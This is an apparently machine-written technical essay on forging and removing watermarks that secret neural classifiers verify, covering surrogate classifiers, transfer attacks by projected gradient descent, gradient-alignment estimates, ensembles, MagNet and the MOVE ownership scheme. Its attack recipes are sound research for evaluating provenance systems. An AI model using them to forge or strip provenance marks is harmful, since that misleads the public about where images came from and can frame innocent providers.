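# Forging watermarks that are verified by a secret classifier

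## Watermarks checked by a classifier, and what it means to forge one

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a digital object so that it can be found later. In machine learning, "model watermark" can mean either a mark in a model or a mark in its outputs. To mark a model, the owner trains it to carry a hidden peculiarity. If the same peculiarity turns up in a rival's product, it is evidence that the rival copied the model. To mark outputs, the provider of an image generator hides a faint pattern in every picture, so that a later check can show where the picture came from. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, treats the two separately because their goals and technical problems differ. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format.

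In some schemes of both kinds, a trained neural network decides whether the mark is present. The watermark's owner, the defender, holds this network and may keep it private. If so, a forger who wants the defender's mark on something the defender never marked cannot experiment on the real network. The forger can still train a substitute classifier (many papers say "surrogate"), find a change to the input that fools the substitute, and submit the result to the real verifier. Zhao and colleagues remark that forgeries of image watermarks made this way often transfer, meaning that a change computed on one network also succeeds against another. The question here is how far that holds when the defender keeps the network secret.

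### From an input to a verdict

A verification model takes an input and returns a numerical score. When the watermark is in a generator's outputs, the input is the output itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind built for Google's own generators, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. One network, the encoder, adds an invisible pattern to a finished image. A second network, the decoder, is a two-class classifier that learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones. After training, the defender picks a threshold and counts an image as marked if the decoder's score is above it.

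A mark in a model is read less directly, because the defender can often only query the suspect model and examine its answers. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), the owner counts how many of the suspect's answers to 50 trigger inputs match the planted ones, and claims the model if the count passes a threshold. *FIT-Print* (2025) uses the share of wrong bits in an extracted fingerprint, so a low number suggests a copy. A trained network can replace these counting rules, as in the ownership scheme MOVE, and can also examine a model's weights directly. *RIGA* (2019) trained a detector on sorted weights to separate marked models from unmarked ones, but only as an adversary for training the marked model to look unmarked.

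The threshold fixes the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked inputs that the verification model wrongly accepts. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, give a common example. Each image carries a 48-bit message, the score is the number of decoded bits that agree with the expected message, and the threshold is 44. If the bits decoded from an unmarked image behaved like fair coin tosses, the chance of 44 or more agreements would be

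$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=44}^{48}\binom{48}{k}=\frac{213{,}053}{2^{48}}\approx 7.6\times 10^{-10}.$$

A provider that gives each of its 1,000 users a separate message tests every image against all 1,000 messages. The chance of at least one false match rises to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still below a target of one in a million.

Decoded bits do not usually behave like fair coins, however, so Gowal and colleagues set aside *n* unmarked images and count how many score at least as high as the image under test. That count plus one, divided by *n* + 1, is the image's p-value. A defender who accepts only images with a p-value of at most α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. A smaller α requires more unmarked images, since with 999 of them the smallest possible p-value is one in a thousand.

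Both calculations describe images that nobody prepared to deceive the network. A forger deliberately searches for images that the network wrongly accepts, and we cannot tell how long that search will take from a false-positive rate of one in a million. A decoder could have a very low false-positive rate on ordinary photographs and still accept almost any photograph after a change too small to see.

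### Verification by a key

Cryptographic schemes rely on a secret key instead of a secret classifier. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) hides marks in the layout of computer chips. The embedding and checking methods are public, but a secret key, fed through the standard function HMAC-SHA256, selects which parts of the layout carry the mark and what values they should take. Predicting those choices without the key would require telling the function's outputs from random ones, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. An attacker can still try keys one by one, but each extra bit of key length doubles the work. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) points out that the master key of T2SMark, an image watermark, has only 16 bits, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

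Zhao and colleagues formally define a watermark as unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time can produce new content that passes the check, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the key grows. The attacker may first request as many marked outputs as that time allows. Digital signatures can meet this standard even when the key used for checking is public. But such a strict check must reject any image that differs at all from what the generator produced, while a useful detector has to tolerate compression and cropping. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose two separate checks on the same mark, a tolerant one for detection and a strict one for attribution.

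The false-positive rate also means something different in the two settings. With a key, it is a probability over the random draw of the key and holds for each image separately, so few keys would flag any given photograph. A single trained network involves no random draw, so it either always flags a given photograph or never does, and the rate is an average over some collection of photographs. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) makes the same distinction and excludes deterministic "AI detectors" from its definition of a watermarking scheme.

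### Forgery and removal

Forgery means making the verification model accept something the defender never marked (a false positive), whereas removal means making it reject something the defender did mark (a false negative). Both attacks usually work under a perturbation budget, which limits how much the altered image can differ from the original, because a ruined image is useless to either attacker.

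A propagandist who generates a picture of a riot that never happened can strip its watermark, so that the check finds nothing and the picture passes for a photograph. Forgery can instead discredit a genuine photograph, when someone it incriminates adds a generator's watermark and dismisses it as machine-made. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger, along with the false attribution of harmful content to a provider whose model never made it. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) calls forgery more damaging to provenance than removal, because a claim about where an image came from depends entirely on the false-positive rate, which the usual robustness tests do not measure.

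Forgery is usually also harder than removal. In the 48-bit example, a marked image starts with all 48 bits matching, and a remover has to change any five of them to fall below the threshold of 44. An unmarked image matches on about 24 bits by chance, so a forger has to correct about 20 of the wrong bits. Similarly, when a classifier names one of several possible sources, removal succeeds if the classifier names any other source, while forgery requires it to name one source chosen in advance.

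Experiments support this for generators that build an image from a sequence of discrete tokens. In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), forgery succeeded only in some white-box settings, where the attacker has the networks that the verifier uses. Each token corresponds to a cell in a high-dimensional space, and a forged image has to land in the right cells for many tokens at once. This was easier when the space had fewer dimensions.

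Forgery can still be easy. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, review recent attacks on watermarks that neural networks embed and read without a key, and conclude that erasing, copying and forging them are all simple and require few resources. Copying avoids the difficulty described above because the forger takes a pattern that already has the right bits.

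### What a forger may know

Results on forgery mean little without a statement of what the forger had to work with. The possibilities that matter here are these:

- Nothing about the scheme. *WMCopier* (2025) calls this the "no-box" setting: the forger cannot embed marks in images of their own choice or run the detector, and only collects marked images from sharing sites or from the service itself.
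- The training recipe. The forger knows the architecture and the training procedure and can repeat them, but ends up with a different network. The forger that Wang and colleagues consider knows the recipe for the verifier's secret network, though not its weights or which ready-made encoders supply its input.
- The task, meaning what the network learned to predict. A published recipe normally gives this away, but a defender can withhold it.
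- The weights. This permits a white-box attack: the forger computes how the score responds to each pixel and adjusts the pixels accordingly, with no need of a substitute.
- The answers to queries. The forger submits images and sees the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues separate a bare yes or no from a detailed probability, and count the number of permitted queries as a further condition.

These are independent. A forger may see verdicts without knowing the recipe, or the reverse. The second case is called an offline attack because the forger gets no answers from the verification model, and it is the fairest test of what secrecy alone achieves.

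How a detector is deployed largely determines which case applies. One that runs only inside a company exposes the least, while a downloadable one exposes everything. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. For SynthID-Image, they aim to make black-box attacks, those by people without the weights, computationally infeasible at scale. They consider this more achievable than holding off a determined attacker who has the weights.

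### Whether a network's weights can serve as a key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. *Steganography Security* (2018) traces the use of this principle in the study of hidden data to 2002 work by Furon and colleagues. Learned watermarks generally don't follow it. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), giving third parties the means to detect a watermark also gives them information that helps them remove or forge it.

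*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for three-dimensional scenes, presents the argument for using a private detector instead of a key. Outsiders cannot run the detector, and nobody has to generate, distribute, store or replace keys. The paper then rejects this approach as "security by obscurity", because a single leak lets an attacker optimise directly against the detector. That criticism is fair if the whole design is secret, but less obviously so if the defender publishes the design and training recipe and hides only the weights. Such a scheme follows Kerckhoffs's principle in form, with the weights as a very long key, so the objection has to be that weights do not behave as a key should.

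There are good grounds for that objection. A 128-bit key offers protection because a guess with even one wrong bit is useless. But two networks trained on the same task from different random starting points may have no weights in common and still agree on most inputs. The forger therefore doesn't need the defender's weights, only a network whose loss landscape (how its error varies as the input changes) is similar enough in the places that matter. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) draws the general point from older work by Cox and colleagues, who held that an attacker can break a watermark without recovering its secret exactly.

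The effective key length, which Bas and Furon proposed in 2013, expresses in bits the chance that a guessed key works, whether or not it is the true key. If one in eight freshly trained substitutes led to an accepted forgery, the secret weights would have an effective key length of three bits, however many parameters the network has. This figure slightly understates the defender's protection, because someone trying keys can often tell when one works, whereas an offline forger cannot tell which of eight candidate forgeries will pass.

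Hiding only part of a network can give even less protection. Many image watermark decoders end in a linear layer that turns a list of *L* numbers into the message bits. Gesny and Giboulot suppose that the defender publishes everything except that layer. The attacker marks *L* + 1 images with known messages (769 images if *L* is 768), runs them through the public part of the decoder, and solves the resulting linear equations for the hidden layer.

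Weights are also awkward to use as a key in practice. A defender can replace a leaked ordinary key immediately, but replacing leaked weights requires training a new network that can still read the marks already in circulation. Wang and colleagues, whose scheme relies on both kinds of secret, acknowledge that their hidden network, unlike their watermark key, "carries no computational guarantee", and they test experimentally what it protects against.

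So far, only the weights have been secret. The task is public, so the forger knows what to train a substitute to do. A defender can also keep the task secret. *SPRINT* (2025) identifies which generator made an image from traces that the generator leaves anyway, with no added watermark. Any forger could imitate a network trained to name the generator, so the verifier instead trains networks to reconstruct pixels at secret coordinates. These coordinates seem more like a key than weights do, since the defender can choose them at random and a forger without them does not know what a substitute should predict. Like secret weights, they come with no proof of security, because a substitute trained on other coordinates, or on naming generators, might still respond to the same traces.

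## How a substitute classifier yields a forgery, and when it transfers

A forger who lacks the verification model can attack it in four steps:

1. Collect marked and unmarked examples. For an image generator's watermark, ordinary photographs can serve as the unmarked ones.
2. Train a substitute classifier to tell the two apart. A forger who knows the defender's recipe repeats it, and one who doesn't can use a standard image classifier. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (2024) describes substitutes built on ResNet-18, a small network of this kind.
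3. Take an input that the defender never marked and change it by projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step the forger moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the substitute's score. If the total change now exceeds the perturbation budget, the forger pulls the image back to the nearest point within it.
4. Submit the result to the real verifier.

An offline forger learns nothing from the verifier before the last step, so stopping as soon as the substitute accepts is unwise. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) have their attacker use the largest change allowed to make the substitute as confident as possible, because confident attacks transfer better than minimal ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on five networks that sort photographs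 into 1,000 categories. Changes of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels (root mean square, on a scale of 0 to 255) always fooled the network they were computed on, but fooled another network at most 16% of the time. Changes of about 23 levels fooled other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

An accurate substitute is not enough either. In *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of image watermarks, attacks computed on an accurate substitute failed against the real detectors, possibly because the networks relied on different features. The forger needs both networks to respond similarly when an image changes, which accuracy on ordinary images does not measure.

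### How much of the gain carries over

Let *s*(*x*) be the verification model's score for an input *x*, shifted so that the model accepts when *s* is at least 0. Write *g* for the gradient of *s* at *x*, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and *ĝ* for the gradient of the substitute's score. A forger who spends the whole budget ε in one step along *ĝ* changes the input by δ = ε*ĝ*/‖*ĝ*‖. If the verification model's score is roughly linear near *x*, then

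$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\delta^{\top}g=s(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients and cos θ is the gradient alignment. (In a two-class network, the gradients of the loss and of the score lie along the same line, so either pair gives the same cosine.) In a white-box attack, cos θ is 1 and the score rises by ε‖*g*‖. The alignment is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

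Demontis and colleagues derived this relation for the loss. They tested it on handwritten digits and found that better-aligned pairs of classifiers also had a higher ratio of transferred errors to white-box errors.

The formula changes slightly if the budget limits each pixel separately. The forger then moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of *ĝ*, and the surviving fraction is

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

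This weights each pixel by its importance to the verification model, then takes the total weight of the pixels where the networks agree on the direction and subtracts the total weight of those where they disagree.

Suppose an unmarked image scores −3, ‖*g*‖ is 1 and the forger's budget is 4. A white-box forger reaches −3 + 4 = +1, and the verifier accepts. With a substitute whose alignment is 0.3, the forger gains only 1.2 and ends at −1.8. To succeed with this budget, the forger needs 4 cos θ ≥ 3, or an alignment of at least 0.75. With the original substitute, the forger would need a budget of 3/0.3 = 10, whereas the white-box forger needs 3.

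The defender can also affect the outcome by training a network with smaller gradients. If ‖*g*‖ were 0.5 and the image still scored −3, even the white-box forger would reach only −1. Halving all the scores would not help, because it would halve the deficit along with the gradient. The outcome depends on the deficit divided by ‖*g*‖, which estimates how far the image is from the acceptance boundary.

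An alignment of 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/√196,608 ≈ 0.002 with any given gradient. A random step of length 4 would move the score in the example by about 0.009, and would be equally likely to lower or raise it. Useful transfer therefore depends on what the two networks have in common.

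### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that *g* stays constant over the whole step. The next term in the expansion, ½δᵀ*H*δ, measures how the score curves along the step, where *H* is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. If the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the linear estimate is wrong by at most *L*ε²/2. In the example this bound is 8*L*, so the white-box forger is certain to succeed only if *L* is at most 0.125, and the verifier is certain to reject the transferred forgery only if *L* is below 0.225.

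Doubling the budget doubles the linear gain but quadruples the possible error, so the estimate is least reliable for large changes. Proofs of transfer usually need this kind of limit on curvature. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks commercial models that read images and text. It assumes such a limit and shows that its method outperforms a simpler one after a single step of limited size.

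PGD recomputes the substitute's gradient at each of its many steps, so the final score depends on how well the two networks' gradients align along the whole path. The alignment may be poor at the original image and better further on, or the reverse, so a cosine measured only at the start can understate or overstate the alignment along the rest of the path.

### Shared data, architecture and features

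Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured what makes an attack designed for one two-class network work on another. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 fake images to pass as authentic on each detector, and tested the altered images on all the others.

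Attacks transferred better when the substitute and target classifiers shared an architecture, a kind of pretraining or training data, but the size of each gain depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, sharing the exact architecture mattered most and added 22 percentage points to the success rate. The other attack optimised each change to survive small rotations, shifts and added noise. With that attack, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. A defender who publishes the training recipe lets an attacker match all three.

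Transfer was low on average, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. But the rate was 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if either attack succeeded with any eligible substitute. It was this high even though they excluded substitutes with the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. A forger who can submit every version and needs only one to pass can reach that rate, but an offline forger with a single submission cannot.

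Networks can also share features without sharing an architecture. Adversarial training teaches a network on inputs altered to fool it, so it learns to rely on patterns that small changes cannot easily disturb. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that networks trained this way make better substitutes than ordinary ones. They respond to broad, meaningful parts of an image, while ordinary networks often depend on small local details that other architectures ignore. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to, and found almost no similarity between ordinary classifiers but consistent similarity between adversarially trained ones. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers, even with plain PGD.

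A defender can use adversarial training to make the verification model harder to fool with a small change, which corresponds to a smaller ‖*g*‖ in the formula. But this training may also increase cos θ with any substitute that the forger has trained in the same way.

### Smooth substitutes and ensembles

The forger can improve the odds of transfer by choosing a smoother substitute. A network that fits its training data very closely tends to have a jagged loss landscape, with many small peaks and dips that happen to result from its particular training examples. PGD can stop at one of these near the starting image, producing a forgery that the substitute accepts but another network rejects. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports an extreme case, an attack that always succeeded on its source network but transferred poorly to other architectures.

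Demontis and colleagues measured this instability by retraining the substitute on fresh samples of data and calculating the variance of its loss at a fixed input. They trained classifiers to separate handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for the target and a different 5,900 for the substitute. They made no queries to the target. For every type of classifier they compared, the more strongly regularised version, whose training penalised complicated functions more heavily, was the better substitute. Attacks built on substitutes trained with a fifth of the data transferred about as well. These were small classifiers on an easy task, but the results suggest that a forger may not need much data or an exact copy of the defender's network.

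Training several substitutes and attacking them all together helps for a related reason. Suppose, as a simplification, that each network's gradient has a part common to all networks trained for the task and a private part that points in an unrelated direction. If any two networks have alignment *c*, the average gradient of *k* substitutes has an alignment with the verification model of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)/k}}.$$

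As *k* grows, the private parts of the substitutes cancel and the common part remains. With *c* = 0.3, four substitutes raise the alignment from 0.3 to about 0.44, and 32 raise it to 0.53. The alignment cannot exceed √0.3 ≈ 0.55 however many substitutes are used, because the verification model also has a private part that the forger never sees. In the earlier example, the forger would still end below −0.8. An ensemble could reach the required 0.75 only if *c* were above 0.56. In this simplified picture, secret weights protect the defender only through the private part of the gradient.

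Liu and colleagues introduced attacks computed on an ensemble of networks. They computed changes on four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth. With changes of about 17 brightness levels, smaller than those they had used with single networks, the fifth network labelled at most 6% of the altered images correctly. The benefit depends on the substitutes being different from one another, and training each from scratch takes a lot of computation. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends deriving varied substitutes from a few base networks as a compromise.

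### Forging a chosen mark

Most of these results concern untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network outputs any wrong label. This is enough to forge a watermark against a two-class verifier, since only one wrong label is possible. But forging a particular message or source resembles a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen label, and targeted attacks transfer much less well.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, changes computed on one network made another give the chosen label 0% to 4% of the time, and larger changes barely helped. When the changes were computed on four networks together, a fifth gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which network was held out. They also tested images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose training data and labels they did not know. It gave a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the images computed on several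 networks together and 2% of those computed on a single network.

*Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (Qi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains targeted transfer by the density of the training data. The density around a training example is the number of examples of the same class within a distance *r*, divided by the volume of that region. Where this density is high, separately trained networks have seen many similar examples and should give similar outputs. A forgery should therefore transfer better if the forger pushes the input towards the densest part of the target class instead of just over the nearest boundary.

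Their theorem bounds the expected difference between two networks' outputs in such a region. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks with the square root of the density, down to the networks' average difference on the training examples. But it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only below 1. Ignoring constant factors, getting it below 1 for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels would take more than 10^15,000 training examples in one neighbourhood, so the theorem guarantees nothing for real images. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement weakens in higher dimensions, but argue that the networks should still agree more in dense regions than in sparse ones.

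The practical evidence is stronger. Density can't be measured directly for images, so the attack uses training examples on which a network has a low loss and small gradients, which are expected to lie in dense regions. A second network is then trained to alter images so that a substitute represents them like these examples. With one ResNet-50 as the substitute, seven other networks gave the altered images the chosen label 52% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the best earlier method. A refined version reached 53%, but only about 4% against two adversarially trained networks.

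Qi and colleagues then applied the method to watermarks. They imagined several companies, each with its own secret decoder, and trained a substitute classifier to identify which company's watermark an image carried. An attack succeeded if it made an image marked by one company decode to a valid message of another. This counts as forgery here, although the starting images already carried another company's mark.

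In the easiest setting, four companies used HiDDeN, an early neural watermark, each with a single 5-bit message. The attack made over 90% of other companies' images appear to come from the company whose decoder was trained to withstand both cropping and compression. Random bits would match a 5-bit message only 3% of the time, so the substitute had learned something that transferred. Qi and colleagues found that watermarks trained to survive more kinds of editing were easier to imitate, and suggest that such watermarks use more regular patterns.

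The attack was much less successful when three companies used different watermarks and each had eight valid messages. The table shows the forgery rates for four versions of the attack and the rate expected from random bits.

| Message length | Random bits | Gaussian noise | Attack on FED | Attack on HiDDeN | Attack on Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 25% | 0.5–0.7% | 22–31% | 13–33% | 6–19% |
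| 10 bits | 0.8% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–14% | 0–0.05% | 0.1–0.6% |
| 15 bits | 0.02% | 0% | 0–0.01% | 0–0.05% | 0% |
| 20–30 bits | under 0.001% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 5-bit results are less alarming than they look next to those for noise, because eight of the 32 possible messages were valid. An attack that merely scrambled the decoder's output would succeed a quarter of the time. The only success rate far above chance is the 14% at 10 bits, from one version of the attack on the FED watermark. With 30-bit messages, the attack did not move the bits towards the target. Between 61% and 65% of the decoded bits matched the closest valid message, and about 63% would match the closest of eight messages by chance.

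A likely reason is that the substitute had learned only which company made a mark, not the mark's individual bits. When each company has one message, identifying the company also identifies the message. When each has eight, a gradient towards the company doesn't indicate which bits to change. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a forger who trains a substitute to read the message itself. The study's near-total removal rates are also less impressive than they look, because a watermark counted as erased if one bit changed, and random noise often erased about as many.

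### Whether different loss landscapes prevent forgery

A defender might argue that a forgery fitted to one network will fail on another trained separately, because their loss landscapes differ. The networks tested by Liu and colleagues did have very different gradients, with average cosines between networks of 0.01 to 0.04. By the linear estimate, a transferred attack would keep at most 4% of its white-box gain.

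Yet a single step of about 23 brightness levels along one network's gradient made other networks mislabel 75% to 93% of the images. Liu and colleagues plotted the regions in which each network labelled an example image correctly, and the boundaries had similar shapes. A long step backwards along the gradient should have made the correct label more certain, but even that led out of the region sooner than a step in a random direction. The gradient changes too much over such distances for its starting value to predict the effect of the step.

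This counts against the defender's argument, but mainly for removal, where the attacker only has to leave a region. When Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step towards a chosen label, other networks gave that label at most 2% of the time, and even the network that supplied the gradient rarely gave it. Differences between landscapes obstruct a crude forger, but the ensemble results show that a more careful forger can partly overcome them.

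Some defenders try to make the landscapes differ more. *DRIFT* (2025) places several filters in front of a classifier and trains them so that their gradients diverge. Its theorem limits the expected probability that a change computed on one filter succeeds on the others to order ε*G*ρ, where *G* bounds the size of the gradients and ρ bounds their average agreement. However, the argument relies on the same linear approximation, and it covers only the defender's own filters, not how well a forger's separately trained substitutes align with the defender's network. In the worst case no training would help, since *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) constructs tasks with attacks that fool every efficient defender.

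The best-known test of hiding one network among several is *MagNet* (2017), which protected an image classifier with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce ordinary images. Some served as detectors and rejected images they reproduced badly. Another, the reformer, replaced each remaining image with a reconstruction to remove small malicious changes before classification. To stop attackers who knew the design, the defender trained eight reformers with a penalty for resembling one another, and secretly chose one at random for each use. The paper compares this choice to the randomness of a cryptographic key.

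In the first results, an attack computed on one reformer reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero if MagNet used that reformer, but accuracy stayed between 90% and 94% if it used any other. Accuracy was about 81% when MagNet chose at random among all eight. The test used attacks that stopped as soon as they crossed the boundary, the kind least likely to transfer, and each attack targeted only one reformer. MagNet argued that an attacker would have to fool all the autoencoders at once, but the experiment did not include an attack that tried to do so.

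Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, implemented that attacker. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for one small change that fooled the classifier through all 32 and passed all their detectors. They required a margin of confidence and made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%. The resulting images made the defended classifier give a chosen wrong label 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on small colour photographs. The changes were 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than those needed without the defence, but remained small.

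Someone who trained enough copies of MagNet's networks could defeat it, even though the networks differed and attacks on individual networks failed to transfer. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) later found that MagNet also failed against attackers who did not know it was there, if they measured the size of a change differently.

MagNet is an imperfect guide to secret verification models because only its autoencoders were secret, and the attacker knew every weight of the classifier. An autoencoder that works well leaves ordinary images almost unchanged, so the attacker's 32 systems and the defender's real one were bound to behave similarly. A forger has to reconstruct much more if the defender hides the entire network, and even more if the task is secret, as in SPRINT.

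Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone whose defence relies on hidden parameters attack it using a copy trained in the same way. For a watermark, that means training many substitutes, attacking them jointly with a confidence margin, and testing the resulting forgeries on a verification model that was not used in the attack. The same test applies to recent schemes such as the one by Wang and colleagues, where the forger may also have the owner's image generator.

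## Model ownership: MOVE's private meta-classifier and false ownership claims

MOVE is a scheme for proving that an image classifier was stolen. A trained network that the owner keeps private decides whether a suspect model is stolen, which makes MOVE a natural target for an attack that uses substitute classifiers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed it to detect several kinds of theft: copying the model's file, training the copy a little further (fine-tuning), and training a new model to imitate the original's answers (distillation).

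### From restyled images to a verdict

The defender picks 10% of the training images at random and uses a ready-made style-transfer network to redraw them in the style of an oil painting, keeping their labels the same. The defender then trains the protected model, *V*, on the restyled and unchanged images together. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 92.0% with restyling and 91.8% without. But *V* also learns something about the painting's style, which a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs is unlikely to learn.

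Most earlier schemes train the model to give a wrong label whenever a small trigger pattern appears. This mark may not survive if a thief uses the model to train a new one. Li and colleagues marked a model this way and distilled a copy from it without using its training data. The original gave the planted label to every trigger image, but the copy gave it to only 3.84% of them. The trigger also creates a security risk, because anyone who discovers it can control the model's answers.

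MOVE plants no wrong labels, so the defender has no answers to count and needs a trained network to detect the influence of the style. For comparison, the defender trains a benign twin, *B*, on the original images. A two-class network called the meta-classifier, *C*, then learns to tell the responses of *V* from those of *B*. If the defender can get hold of the suspect's weights, the response to a restyled image *x′* with label *y* consists of the signs of the loss gradient. This gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights θ, not the pixels:

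$$g_V(x')=\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(V(x'),y)\big),\qquad g_B(x')=\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(B(x'),y)\big).$$

*C* learns to output +1 for the first and −1 for the second. This requires the suspect to have the same architecture as *V*. If it doesn't, the defender has to train a model with the suspect's architecture on the same data.

If the defender can only query the suspect, the response is the change in its class probabilities when the original image *x* is replaced by the restyled one:

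$$d_V(x,x')=V(x')-V(x),\qquad d_B(x,x')=B(x')-B(x).$$

One such difference carries too little information to train a good meta-classifier. The defender therefore computes the difference for five versions of the restyled image (unchanged, flipped, and shifted in three directions) and joins the results. With ten classes, *C* receives 50 numbers.

To judge a suspect model *S*, the defender draws *m* restyled images and runs *C* on the responses of both *S* and *B*. Let μ_S and μ_B be the probabilities that *C* outputs +1 for each model. The null hypothesis is that μ_S = μ_B, and the alternative is that μ_S is larger. If *D* is the difference between the two outputs for one image, with mean *D̄* and standard deviation *s* over the sample, the test statistic is

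$$t=\frac{\bar D\,\sqrt m}{s}.$$

The defender declares the suspect stolen if the resulting p-value is below a chosen level. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, where Δμ = μ_S − μ_B. Li and colleagues used 10 images when they had the weights and 100 when they could only query the model.

| Suspect model | Δμ, with weights | p-value, with weights | Δμ, queries only | p-value, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
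| Direct copy | 0.97 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.84 | 10⁻⁷⁴ |
| Distilled with the original training data | 0.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.54 | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Distilled without data | 0.52 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.39 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fine-tuned | 0.50 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Trained on the victim's labels | 0.52 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 10⁻³ |
| Trained on the victim's full output scores | 0.54 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

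MOVE detected every kind of theft and did not flag the independent model as stolen. With access to the weights, a standard trigger watermark identified only the direct copy, and its p-values for the other five thefts were all 0.20 or more.

A p-value of 10⁻⁷⁴ reflects uncertainty about which images the defender drew. It does not measure the risk of a false accusation, which depends on how much independently trained models differ from one another. The comparison includes only one independent model, and clearing one model rules out only false-accusation rates above 95%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out rates above 1%, the defender would have to clear about 300 independent models.

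A very small difference can also be statistically significant in this test. For the model trained on the victim's labels, a Δμ of 0.07 gave a p-value of about 0.001 with 100 images. With all 5,000 restyled images, a Δμ of 0.01 would be significant at the 1% level if the outputs varied as much from image to image. Any slight but consistent difference in the wrong direction between an innocent model and the twin could then count as proof of theft.

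### What an outsider could forge

Li and colleagues tested MOVE against attempts to remove the mark, but these tests did not include forgery. In one test, fine-tuning stolen models on up to 20% of the clean training images weakened the evidence, but the p-values stayed below 0.01. The other tests used tools for finding planted triggers. One maps the image regions that most influence a prediction, another overlays other pictures and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, and a third tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. None of these tools revealed anything useful, because MOVE has no fixed trigger and no wrong label to find.

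An outsider attempting a forgery would need a substitute meta-classifier. The training method is public and requires photographs like the defender's, a style-transfer network, and enough computing power to train two classifiers and a meta-classifier. The defender's own images are unnecessary. When Li and colleagues ran the test on restyled images that the model had never seen, Δμ for a direct copy was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for training images. The outsider would lack only the style image. MOVE also worked with two other styles, so the defender can choose the style freely, and it acts as a partly secret task.

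A forger who learns the style hardly needs a substitute meta-classifier. The forger can train any classifier on photographs restyled in the same way, as the defender did, and the real meta-classifier should accept it. A forger who has to guess the style could train substitutes on several styles and adjust a model's weights until all of them accept it. Whether this would work depends on how a meta-classifier trained on one style responds to another, which the experiments do not measure.

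Transfer seems more likely when the defender can only query the model, because the 50 numbers mean the same thing for every model with the same ten classes. When the defender has the weights, the meta-classifier receives one sign for each weight, and weights in separately trained networks do not correspond. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its answers unchanged but moves the signs to different positions. A substitute trained on the forger's own networks would therefore learn a different arrangement from the defender's. This also makes it surprising that the real meta-classifier recognises distilled copies at all.

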